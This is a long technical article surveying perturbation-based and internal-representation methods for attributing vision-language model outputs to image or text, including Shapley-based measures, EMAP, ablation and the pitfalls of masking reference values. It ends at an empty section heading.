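# Internal-representation and perturbation-based methods for explaining multimodal model predictions

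## What does it mean to say that a multimodal model used the image or the text?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, text or sound. Much of the work on explaining these models concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text and produce a text, a label or a score for how well the image and text match. A VLM can caption a photograph, answer a question about a chart or draft a report on a medical scan.

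Explaining a multimodal model's prediction means identifying what the prediction depended on. The explanation is usually an attribution, a score for how much an image patch, a word, a whole modality or a component of the network contributed to the output. Perturbation-based methods change the input, for instance by blacking out the image, and attribute the resulting change in the output to whatever they changed. Internal-representation methods derive the score from the values computed inside the network as it produces the output.

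*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a diagnostic model that takes a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and reports pneumonia. The model may have combined shadows on the lungs with the symptoms in the notes, or it may have relied on the word "cough", which often accompanies the label "pneumonia" in training data, without using the X-ray. A heatmap over the lungs and a highlight on "cough" would look sensible in both cases, so a clinician could wrongly conclude from them that the X-ray supported the diagnosis.

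### From pixels to an answer

Suppose we give LLaVA 1.5, a popular open VLM, a photograph of a banana and the question "What color is the banana?" *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first steps. The software crops the image to a square and divides it into 576 patches. An image encoder, trained on pairs of images and captions, turns each patch into a vector. An adapter, a much smaller network, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model takes as input. The software splits the question into words and pieces of words, called text tokens, and looks up a vector for each. The visual and text tokens then enter the language model as one sequence.

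Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write out what happens next. Every position i in the sequence holds a vector, its hidden state h, and every layer ℓ updates it by addition:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

The term f comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The term a comes from attention, which forms a weighted mix of information from other positions, with weights that the model computes afresh for each input. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so anything about the pixels that reaches the word "banana" gets there through attention. A mask keeps each position from attending to later ones. After the last layer L, the model takes the hidden state at the last position N, multiplies it by a matrix E with a row for every word in the vocabulary,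 and turns the products into probabilities:

P = softmax(E · h(N, L))

If "yellow" has the highest probability, the answer is "yellow".

The answer therefore comes from a single vector at a text position, and by the last layer that vector can hold information from both modalities. Image positions can also hold information from the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) put the question before the image and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question referred to that object. On a spatial task, the probe's accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Without a question before the image, it stayed at chance in every layer. Adding up the contributions of the image positions is therefore not enough to determine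 the image's share of an answer.

Newer models differ in how they pass an image to the language model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 cuts an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages each group of 16 neighbouring patches into one visual token, leaving 256 tokens. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token and also adds features from three levels of the image encoder to the hidden states in the language model's first three layers. A researcher who overwrote the visual tokens only at the language model's input would not remove the features added in those layers. Gemma 4 12B Unified has no separate image encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes how it merges small patches into larger ones and projects them directly into the language model.

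*CoME-VL* (2026) calls concatenation, which joins the image and text tokens end to end, a common design in recent models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes two designs that keep the modalities further apart. CLIP has separate encoders for images and texts, and its training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. The modalities meet only when the model compares the finished vectors. Flamingo keeps the visual features out of the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers to the language model, in which text positions attend to those features. The design affects how easily one can separate the modalities afterwards. CLIP produces one vector from the image and another from the text, and in Flamingo one can identify the layers where the image enters, but with concatenation the modalities can mix in any layer.

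### Encoded, needed and used

*Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked the color of a banana and might answer "yellow" from the text alone, by exploiting regularities in its training data. If a VLM receives a photograph of a yellow banana and answers "yellow", saying that it used the image could mean any of three things.

One is whether the colour is *encoded*, meaning that it can be read from the hidden states, for example with a probe. This is a fairly weak finding, because the visual tokens may well carry the colour of a large object whether or not the language model uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of the difference between encoding and use. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can reach high accuracy for properties that a model does not need for its task. Elazar and colleagues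 removed information from a model in a controlled way to separate what a probe can decode from what the model's behaviour depends on.

Another is whether the image is *needed*, meaning that the answer fails without it. A model could probably say that a banana is yellow without seeing it, and the same holds for many questions that seem to depend on the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. *Mirage* also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, this model beat every frontier model tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

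The last question is whether the image is *used*, meaning that it drives the answer in the ordinary, undisturbed run. Removing the image cannot settle this, because it replaces the ordinary run with a different one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither made a difference. Similarly, the pixels and the general knowledge that bananas are yellow may each be enough to produce the answer. The 70–80% in *Mirage* therefore concerns whether the images were needed, and does not mean that text drove 70–80% of the answers when the images were present.

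Experiments with recoloured objects show that a model can use an image even when the question doesn't require it. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, edited photographs of familiar objects to give them the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked three VLMs "What color is this strawberry?". Accuracy was 82–84%, against 82–87% for objects in their true colours. A model that answered from the words alone would have got nearly all the recoloured ones wrong. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, also asked five VLMs a question that can be answered without the image: "What color is a strawberry usually?" With a normally coloured object in the picture, every model was right more than 91% of the time. With a recoloured one, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models often gave the colour in the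 picture instead.

This does not carry over automatically to the yellow banana, where the pixels and general knowledge agree, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which of them produced it. The pixels also do not always override general knowledge. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found systemic deficiencies in how current models classify counterintuitive objects. "The image" may also be too coarse a unit. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which visual tokens had a strong causal effect on the answer and found that they often lay outside the target region, so a model can use the photograph without relying on the part that shows the banana.

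### Two ways to sort the methods

Explanation methods can be sorted by two distinctions, which together give four groups. The first, more familiar distinction is whether a method works with the model's inputs and outputs or examines its internals. Agarwal, for instance, separates methods this way. The second is whether a method observes an ordinary run or intervenes in it and records what changes. Mueller treats this as the main distinction, grouping changes to inputs and changes to activations (the values inside the network) together as causal methods, separate from correlational ones.

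| | Observes the ordinary run | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on inputs and outputs** | Counting which answers a model favours across many images | Masking, blanking or swapping the image or the text |
| **Works on internal states** | Probes, attention maps, decoding hidden states into words | Ablating components, activation patching, attention knockout |

Gradients fit the table awkwardly, since a researcher computes them from an undisturbed run but they estimate what a tiny change would do.

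Some methods are both internal and interventional, so they don't fit a simple contrast between perturbation and internal analysis. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the input or the network to see how the output changes. Lietzow and colleagues ablated parts of the network by setting the outputs of chosen attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) to zero. Zhang and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks chosen tokens from attending to chosen others. Activation patching copies hidden states from a run on one input into a run on another. All of these require access to the network's interior, but like blacking out the image, they test whether disturbing something changes the answer.

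Some experiments can be described either as masking part of the input or as ablating part of the network. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at an object's location with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. Visual tokens are both the input to the language model and an internal state of the VLM as a whole.

The groups also yield different kinds of evidence. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a successful probe as evidence that information is present in a representation, and swaps the representation for one from another input to test whether it plays a causal role. Among causal methods, Lietzow and colleagues distinguish patching, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from ablation, which tests whether it is necessary.

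A researcher's access to a model limits which methods they can use. Perturbing an input requires only queries, so Asadi and colleagues could test closed commercial models. Some perturbation measures also need the model's output probabilities, and the number of queries can grow large. Internal methods need the model's weights or activations, and interventions need the ability to overwrite activations during a run. Lietzow and colleagues used software that reads and writes activations during the forward pass to study models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Agarwal points out that such tools require a great deal of computation on frontier models, which largely confines that work to industrial laboratories.

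### Faithfulness and the case against perturbation

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation that produced the prediction, and merely plausible if it only looks right to a reader. A common concern is that attention maps are not faithful, because a model may attend strongly to a region and still give the same answer when that region is masked, as Agarwal notes. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention-based techniques were nevertheless the most common kind of explanation, and that evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic.

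Two of the more systematic tests come from *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels in the order in which an explanation ranks them, most important first, and records the probability of the predicted class. A sharp drop, and so a small area under the curve, counts in the explanation's favour. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and favours explanations that produce a fast rise and a large area. Both tests perturb the input, so they share the problems of perturbation-based explanations.

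Sim and colleagues think there is a good deal wrong with using perturbation to measure how much each modality contributes. Their survey of modality collapse, in which a model relies on one modality and makes little use of another, found that almost all such measures rely on perturbation. The Perceptual Score, for example, shuffles one modality's features across test examples and records the loss of accuracy. MM-SHAP masks image and text tokens in many combinations and computes Shapley values, a kind of average effect, from the changes in the output.

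Sim and colleagues object that bias in the data can distort such measures. Suppose a model has learned that the word "dog" frequently occurs with pictures that contain grass. If a researcher removes "dog" from the text to see how far the model relies on each modality, the model still does well by using the grass as a hint, and the measure may underestimate what the text contributed. Sim and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods probably do not reflect the real contribution of a modality. They suggest two promising directions: a model-specific method that analyses internal representations directly, and a measure of how far a dataset requires both modalities in the first place. They also concede that existing internal tools, from attention maps to causal tracing, do not directly measure contribution. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues have since taken up the first suggestion in *Quantifying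 Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025), which uses information decomposition to compute contribution scores from a model's embeddings without perturbation.

The example of the dog and the grass supports a weaker conclusion than Sim and colleagues draw from it. If the model does as well without the word, the measure correctly shows that the word was not needed. It is misleading only if someone takes it as a measure of whether the model used the word. The trained model has also learned the association between dogs and grass, so examining hidden states instead of masking inputs does not remove it. A probe for "dog" might succeed on states that encode only grass. Causal tracing, which the survey lists among the internal tools, is also an intervention, since it involves corrupting a run and observing the output.

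## How do perturbation methods measure contribution?

Perturbation methods differ in how much of the input they change, what they replace the removed part with (black pixels, an average, or part of another example), and what they record afterwards.

Some methods record accuracy or another measure of performance against the correct answers. Others record an output score, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer, whether or not that answer is right. The two can give different results. If blacking out the photograph of a banana lowers the probability of "yellow" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still answers "yellow", so its accuracy is unchanged even though its output score has fallen by a third.

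### Removing or shuffling a whole modality

The simplest approach is to remove a modality and measure how much worse the model does. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, removed one modality and tested how well a model could predict a hidden part of the other, a method they call cross-modal ablation. They tested five models that extend the language model BERT, including LXMERT and ViLBERT. All five had been trained to fill in hidden words in captions and classify hidden regions of images, so the test used the same tasks as their training.

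Frank and colleagues had a model fill in a phrase such as "girl" from the image and the rest of the caption. They compared the model's error when the whole image was present, when the regions showing the girl were removed, and when every region was removed. To remove a region, they replaced its feature vector with the average vector for the dataset, which kept the input fairly close to what the model normally received. They also tested the reverse, having the model classify the object in a hidden region after they overwrote either the matching phrase or the whole caption with mask tokens.

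Removing the image made the models up to 25% worse at filling in words, while removing the caption raised their error on image regions by only 1–10%. The models therefore needed images to predict text much more than they needed text to predict images. Captions may have helped little because the training labels for image regions were noisy. These labels came from an automatic object detector, and its top choice matched human labels only 38% of the time when Frank and colleagues compared them.

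Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, used a different reference value. They replaced the image with one from a randomly chosen test example, so that the model always received a real photograph:

P(image) = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a random image

They averaged over five random images for each question, and did the same for the text by swapping questions. To compare models, they divided the score by each model's accuracy. To compare tasks, they divided it by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

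On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, LXMERT answered 69.0% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with random images and 27.4% with random questions, which gives scores of 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.4%, so LXMERT did worse with random questions than a model that ignored its input. This makes sense because LXMERT was answering the wrong question. Shuffling replaces the right information with misleading information. *SHAPE* (2022) argues that shuffling creates a new dataset in which the modalities are unrelated.

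### Comparing a model with an additive one

Ablation and shuffling cannot distinguish a model that uses one modality to interpret the other from a model that computes separate scores for the image and text and adds them. Removing either modality would hurt the second model's performance, even though it processes each one independently.

To test whether a model uses both modalities, researchers have often compared it with a simpler model or a text-only one. If it performs better, they credit the difference to its use of both modalities. But the difference can easily have another cause. Sim and colleagues point out that adding an image branch to a language model may improve its performance even when the images are irrelevant, because the branch adds trainable parameters.

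Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, compare a model with an additive version of itself instead. Their method, EMAP, takes N texts and N images and runs the model on every possible pairing, including the mismatched ones. It then replaces the model's output f for text tᵢ and image xᵢ with

EMAP(tᵢ, xᵢ) = meanⱼ f(tᵢ, xⱼ) + meanⱼ f(tⱼ, xᵢ) − meanⱼₖ f(tⱼ, xₖ)

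The first term averages the model's output for this text over all images, the second averages its output for this image over all texts, and the third averages its output over all pairings. Hessel and Lee prove that no additive model comes closer to the original on these pairings, measured by squared error. If accuracy drops when EMAP's outputs replace the model's own, the model's interactions between image and text were improving its accuracy.

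The designers of VQAv2 and GQA balanced these datasets so that neither modality would suffice. Replacing LXMERT with its EMAP lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQAv2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. On six of seven tasks built on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures, EMAP did essentially as well as the best model. On one Twitter task, a linear model that adds up image and text features scored 76.1%, and a more flexible model scored 80.9%. The flexible model's EMAP scored 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain remained without any interaction between image and text.

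If the image and the text each supply one yes-or-no fact, additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for combining them, including "both are true" and "at least one is true". The exceptions are XOR, which holds when exactly one of the facts is true, and its opposite. A model whose performance doesn't drop under EMAP may therefore still need both inputs to get the right answer.

### Dividing up the output score

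Measures based on output scores often start from four runs of the model. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the modalities in S are present. For an image I and a text T, the runs give v(IT) with both present, v(I) with only the image, v(T) with only the text, and v(∅) with neither.

A modality's Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, is its average effect over the orders in which the modalities could be added. With two modalities there are only two orders:

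φ(I) = ½[v(I) − v(∅)] + ½[v(IT) − v(T)]

φ(T) = ½[v(T) − v(∅)] + ½[v(IT) − v(I)]

The interaction is what the two contribute together beyond what each contributes alone:

Interaction = v(IT) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

Suppose that a VLM gives "yellow" a probability of 0.1 with neither the photograph nor the question, 0.3 with the photograph alone, 0.6 with the question alone and 0.9 with both. Removing the image from the full input lowers the probability by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and removing the text lowers it by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. These removal effects add up to 0.9, although the two inputs together raised the probability by only 0.8. The excess is the interaction, 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1, which disappears whichever modality one removes and so gets counted twice. The Shapley values split it equally:

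φ(I) = ½(0.2) + ½(0.3) = 0.25

φ(T) = ½(0.5) + ½(0.6) = 0.55

They add up to 0.8, as they should, and the image's share is 31%. A positive interaction, as here, suggests that the modalities together supply something that neither supplies alone (synergy). A negative interaction can mean that they conflict or carry the same information.

The sign of the interaction can depend on the scale of the score, so a claim that a model's modalities interact positively means little without knowing which score the researcher used. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the same two-way split to balance image against text in its explanations of VLM outputs, but it measures the score in log-probability and uses padding tokens as the reference value. Taking natural logarithms of the four values above changes the image's share only from 31% to 34%, but it changes the interaction from +0.1 to −0.69. Adding effects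 on a log scale means multiplying probabilities. The image alone tripled the probability of "yellow" and the question alone multiplied it by six, so without an interaction the two together would have multiplied it by 18, to an impossible 1.8.

### From modalities to patches and words

With more than two parts, the Shapley value averages over every order in which the parts could be added. For part j out of n,

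φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, treat each image patch and each text token as a part. (Anette Frank, the co-author here, is not the Stella Frank of the ablation study.) They set the pixels of absent patches to zero and replace absent words with a mask token. An image and caption come to about 40 parts, which makes about a trillion possible sets, so they draw a random sample of 81. They then add up the absolute values for each modality:

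Text share = Σ|φ(text)| / (Σ|φ(text)| + Σ|φ(image)|)

Because the method adds absolute values, a word that raises the score by 0.2 and a word that lowers it by 0.2 together count as 0.4 for the text, even though their effects cancel out. The text share therefore measures how much the words affect the score in either direction, and it may not match the two-way split in the banana example.

Parcalabescu and Frank prefer output scores to accuracy partly because a model can rely on an image and still get the answer wrong. They also give an example where accuracy fails even though the model is right. Suppose a model that predicts whether captions match images correctly labels a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat as a mismatch. If we delete the photograph, the model will still predict a mismatch. Its accuracy stays the same, so an accuracy-based measure gives the image a contribution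 of zero.

Parcalabescu and Frank's results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested were small and produced labels or matching scores instead of free text. On VALSE, a benchmark that pairs images with correct and subtly altered captions, the text share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF. They took the LXMERT figure as evidence that the model relies more on images than on text, a view they attribute to Frank and colleagues, and as evidence against Gat and colleagues' finding that it relies more on text.

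I don't think the disagreement is as large as this suggests.

The studies used different tasks, and LXMERT's text share varies with the task. It is 35.5% for images with their own captions, 62.8% for images with random captions, and 51.5% for questions from VQAv2. The two measures roughly agree when the task is the same. On those same VQAv2 questions, the scores that Gat and colleagues report for LXMERT amount to a text share of 56%.

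*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended MM-SHAP to four generative VLMs with 7 billion parameters each, including two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. These models generate their answers one token at a time, so the method computes Shapley values for every output token, then rescales and averages them. Text contributed more than the image in all four models and on every task. The image contributed more when a model explained an answer than when it gave one, and the difference was larger when the model reasoned in writing before it answered.

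A model can have a high text share even when it took its answer from the image rather than guessing from general knowledge. Masking the word "color" in "What color is the banana?" can ruin such an answer, because the input no longer indicates that the answer should be a colour. Parcalabescu and Frank raised much the same objection to ablation, and it applies to their own measure as well. LXMERT's accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 31% without the image and to 8% without the text, which they thought revealed more about the task than about the model.

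Shapley values are still widely used. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) computes separate contributions for the video, the question and the answer in video question answering. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses Shapley attribution to measure how much VLMs rely on language priors.

### Scoring the interaction

MM-SHAP includes any interaction between the two modalities in their shares. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) presents InterSHAP, which measures the interaction separately, as a fraction of everything the inputs contribute. In the banana example, the image alone adds 0.2, the text alone adds 0.5 and the interaction adds 0.1, so InterSHAP is 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5%. For a dataset, InterSHAP averages each term over the examples before taking absolute values, so positive and negative interactions can cancel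 out.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. InterSHAP attributed 99.7% of the output to interaction when the correct output was the XOR of the two modalities, so that neither was useful alone, and 0% when one modality held all the information. For a network trained on data with no meaningful information, InterSHAP attributed 57.8% of the output to interaction, while EMAP showed that interaction improved performance by only 0.6 points. Both figures are reasonable, because the network had learned to combine its inputs in useless ways.

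InterSHAP scores tend to be low on real data. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, studied four models that predict the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. Interaction made up only 3.0–4.8% of the output, and its share was no higher in the three more accurate models than in the least accurate one. *InfMasking* (2026), which proposes a training method to encourage synergy, reports that InterSHAP scores rose from 0.25% to 8.9% on one dataset and from 3.8% to 6.7% on another.

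Comparing such percentages across papers is risky because formulas and reference values can differ. Swift and colleagues halve the interaction and divide it by a larger total, which would give 5.9% for the banana example instead of 12.5%. When they changed the reference value for a missing modality from an average to zeros, one of their scores rose from 3.0% to 12.1%, probably because zeros are unlike anything the model normally receives.

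MultiSHAP applies the same idea to individual patches and words. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, take a patch i and a word j, and average

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over random sets S of the other patches and words. The result is a grid with one number for every pair. They tested it on CLIP and on ViLT, an early model that answers questions about images. In one case, ViLT wrongly answered "orange" when asked for the colour of the top of a white bottle. The grid showed strong positive interactions between the question and some colourful objects elsewhere in the picture. In another, it correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?" although negative interactions outweighed positive ones. Positive interaction is therefore no sign that a model combined its inputs well.

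*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) also scores interactions for CLIP and similar models. It uses Banzhaf values, which weight sets of parts differently from Shapley values.

### Masking objects when the answer is free text

Image patches rarely line up with whole objects, and a commercial VLM may return only text. PixelSHAP therefore masks objects instead of patches and compares the VLM's text responses. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, uses separate image-recognition models to find and outline the objects in a picture. The method masks the objects one at a time, then in random combinations, and asks the VLM the same question each time. A text-embedding model turns each response into a vector, and v(S) is the similarity between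 the new response and the original one. PixelSHAP uses these similarities to calculate a Shapley value for each object.

To test PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write questions about photographs and name the object that each question required. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 67.5% of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 60.6% for GPT-4o, 52.7% for Llama 3.2 Vision and 49.8% for LLaVA 1.5. Always choosing the most central object would have scored 37.5%. The test compares PixelSHAP's ranking with the object that a model should have relied on, so a mismatch could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model relied on something else. Goldshmidt infers that more advanced models attend more precisely to the relevant objects, which is possible, but PixelSHAP may instead explain those models more accurately.

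The shape of the mask also affected the results. Covering an object with a plain rectangle changed GPT-4o's responses the most, but this method identified the right object less often (53.2%) because the rectangle also hid parts of neighbouring objects. A rectangle that left the neighbours visible gave the best results.

The cost of these methods varies enormously. The table gives the number of forward passes, or runs of the model, for each image-text pair.

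| Method | What it changes | What it records | Forward passes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal ablation | One modality, or the matching part of it | Error on hidden words or regions | 1, plus 1 for each ablation |
| Perceptual Score | One modality, swapped at random | Accuracy | 1, plus 5 for each modality |
| EMAP | Every pairing of N texts and N images | Accuracy of the additive version | N |
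| MM-SHAP | Random sets of p patches and words | Probability or matching score | 2p + 1, or about 81 |
| InterSHAP | Every combination of modalities | Class probabilities | 4 for two modalities |
| MultiSHAP | Pairs of a patch and a word | Answer score or similarity | About 63,000 for 49 patches, 10 words and 128 samples |
| PixelSHAP | Objects, alone and in combination | Similarity between responses | 1, plus 1 for each object and each sampled combination |

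The number of passes EMAP requires grows with the square of the number of pairs, so 500 pairs require 250,000 passes. Hessel and Lee suggest running it on random samples of about 500 pairs when the full test set is too large.

### The case for perturbation

The main argument for perturbation is that it intervenes, so it can show that an input affected the answer, which an attention map cannot. If a researcher changes only the image and the answer changes, the image made the difference, provided the model reliably gives the same answer to the same input. Frank and colleagues add that ablation does not modify the model, whereas a probe adds trained parameters.

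Most perturbation methods work without the model's weights, but their other requirements differ. The Perceptual Score needs correct answers to compare with the model's answers. MM-SHAP and InterSHAP can work without correct answers but need probabilities or similar scores. PixelSHAP requires neither. Wang and Wang describe MultiSHAP as suitable for closed models, but it needs a numerical score for the answer, which a closed model may not provide.

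Finally, perturbation produces testable claims. Frank and colleagues stress that the hypothesis behind an ablation is falsifiable. If removing the image changes nothing, the model did not need the image, even if it used it.

The Perceptual Score led to one such check. Gat and colleagues examined CSS, a training method that had the best accuracy on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between the training and test sets. CSS creates extra training examples by masking important objects or words and changing the answers. On yes-or-no questions, the resulting model scored 83.1% with the right image and 82.5% with a random one, so it hardly needed the images. Gat and colleagues suspected that the extra examples helped mainly by balancing the number of "yes" and "no" answers in training. To test this, they trained LMH, an older method that scored 52.2%, with the answers from CSS's examples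 but the original images and questions. Its score rose to 57.5%, compared with 57.9% for CSS.

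## What goes wrong when part of an input is masked?

The case for perturbation depends on the assumption that masking part of an input removes the information in that part and changes nothing else. This can be nearly true for text, since a researcher can delete a word and leave a shorter sentence. But most image models need a value at every pixel, so a researcher can only replace the pixel values in part of a photograph. The model then responds to the replacements, which are called reference values.

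Masking replaces part of an input with a reference value, which causes three problems. The reference value can carry its own content. The masked image can be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output changes because the input is strange. And every score measures a difference between the real input and the reference value, so changing the reference value can change the score.

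### Black pixels can be evidence

*Faithfulness under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Blacking out the fur of a black cat should remove the evidence for "black cat", but the new pixels are as black as the old ones. The model's confidence may stay the same or rise, and a deletion test would then suggest that the fur did not matter.

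Using another colour doesn't solve the problem, since gray paint is evidence for a gray cat. The shape of the masked area can also carry information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. When half of the patches were black, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "crossword puzzle" and "maze". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable label for a grid of black squares, but it doesn't show which parts of the flatworm the network relied on. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

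### Masked images are unlike the training data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost to masking comes from masked images being unlike the training images. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies from scratch on images masked the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images correctly, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

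Masking much less of the input can also cause trouble. Jain and colleagues found that by the time they had blacked out 25% of an image, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to its original ones. The predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first.

If masking almost any part of an input changes the answer, a change in the answer doesn't show which parts were important. Jain and colleagues showed this with LIME, a method that masks many combinations of image regions and scores each region by its effect on the output. They masked the top regions in each of four rankings: LIME's ranking for ResNet-50 itself, one for a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random starting point, one for a different type of network, and a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish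 a real explanation from a random one.

### The choice of reference value changes the score

Jain and colleagues also ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. From one colour to another, LIME's top-ranked regions overlapped barely more than those of random rankings would have.

The same issue arises in current VLMs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* computes a Shapley-based score that is positive when the text moves the answer towards the one the model would give without the image, and negative when the image moves it away from that answer. The table compares six ways of removing parts of the input, tested on Qwen3-VL-4B with 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. The first column of numbers shows how far the model's output with the whole image removed by each method was from its output for the text alone. A perfect method would give zero.

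| How image parts are removed | Distance from text-only output | Mean score | Mean score on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention to them | 0.37 | −0.330 | +0.181 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | −0.439 | +0.034 |
| Average token | 1.38 | −0.608 | −0.154 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.570 | −0.148 |
| Gray image | 3.27 | −0.426 | −0.030 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 | +0.138 |

Using a black or gray image was far from equivalent to providing no image. The figure for blurring is harder to interpret because a blurred photograph still contains some evidence that should affect the answer.

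Going by the last column, a researcher who blocked attention would conclude that the model's wrong answers tended to follow the text, while one who used black images would conclude the opposite. But the six methods ranked the 100 questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95–0.99 between blocking attention and each of the others. Comparisons between questions therefore seem fairly safe here, but the size and even the sign of an average score are unreliable.

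In some models, the reference value matters very little. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) divides a model's success at predicting brain activity among three modalities. Its maps of each modality's contribution were almost identical (r = 0.994) whether the reference value was an average embedding or a "donor window" of other input. Correlation does not detect a uniform shift across the map, so this result is also better evidence about the pattern of the scores than about their size.

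### How the problems enter a Shapley value

In the earlier banana example, two of the four probabilities, v(∅) and v(T), come from runs without the photograph, so they depend on what replaced it. The table shows how the Shapley values vary when only the replacement changes.

| Replacement for the photograph | v(∅) | v(T) | Image φ(I) | Text φ(T) | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as assumed earlier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 31% |
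| Yellowish, so it supports "yellow" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 8% |
| Strange, so it disrupts the answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 44% |

Every row uses the same model, photograph and question, but the replacements differ. The yellowish replacement already provides most of what the photograph would add, so the photograph gets little credit. The strange replacement makes the model worse at answering the question, and the photograph gets credit for reversing that effect.

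Dividing the image into patches makes this worse. With 40 parts, a given part is added last in only one of every 40 orders, and only then does the calculation use the complete input. The other 97.5% of the weight goes to comparisons between two masked inputs, which are missing about half of their parts on average. ResNet-50's predictions had become largely irrelevant well before that point. A modern VLM may tolerate masking better, but its Shapley values still mostly reflect its behaviour on inputs that nobody would normally give it.

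Estimation shortcuts don't avoid this problem. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses KernelSHAP, which mainly samples sets that are nearly complete or nearly empty, and the nearly empty sets leave almost all of the input masked.

### Phantom attribution

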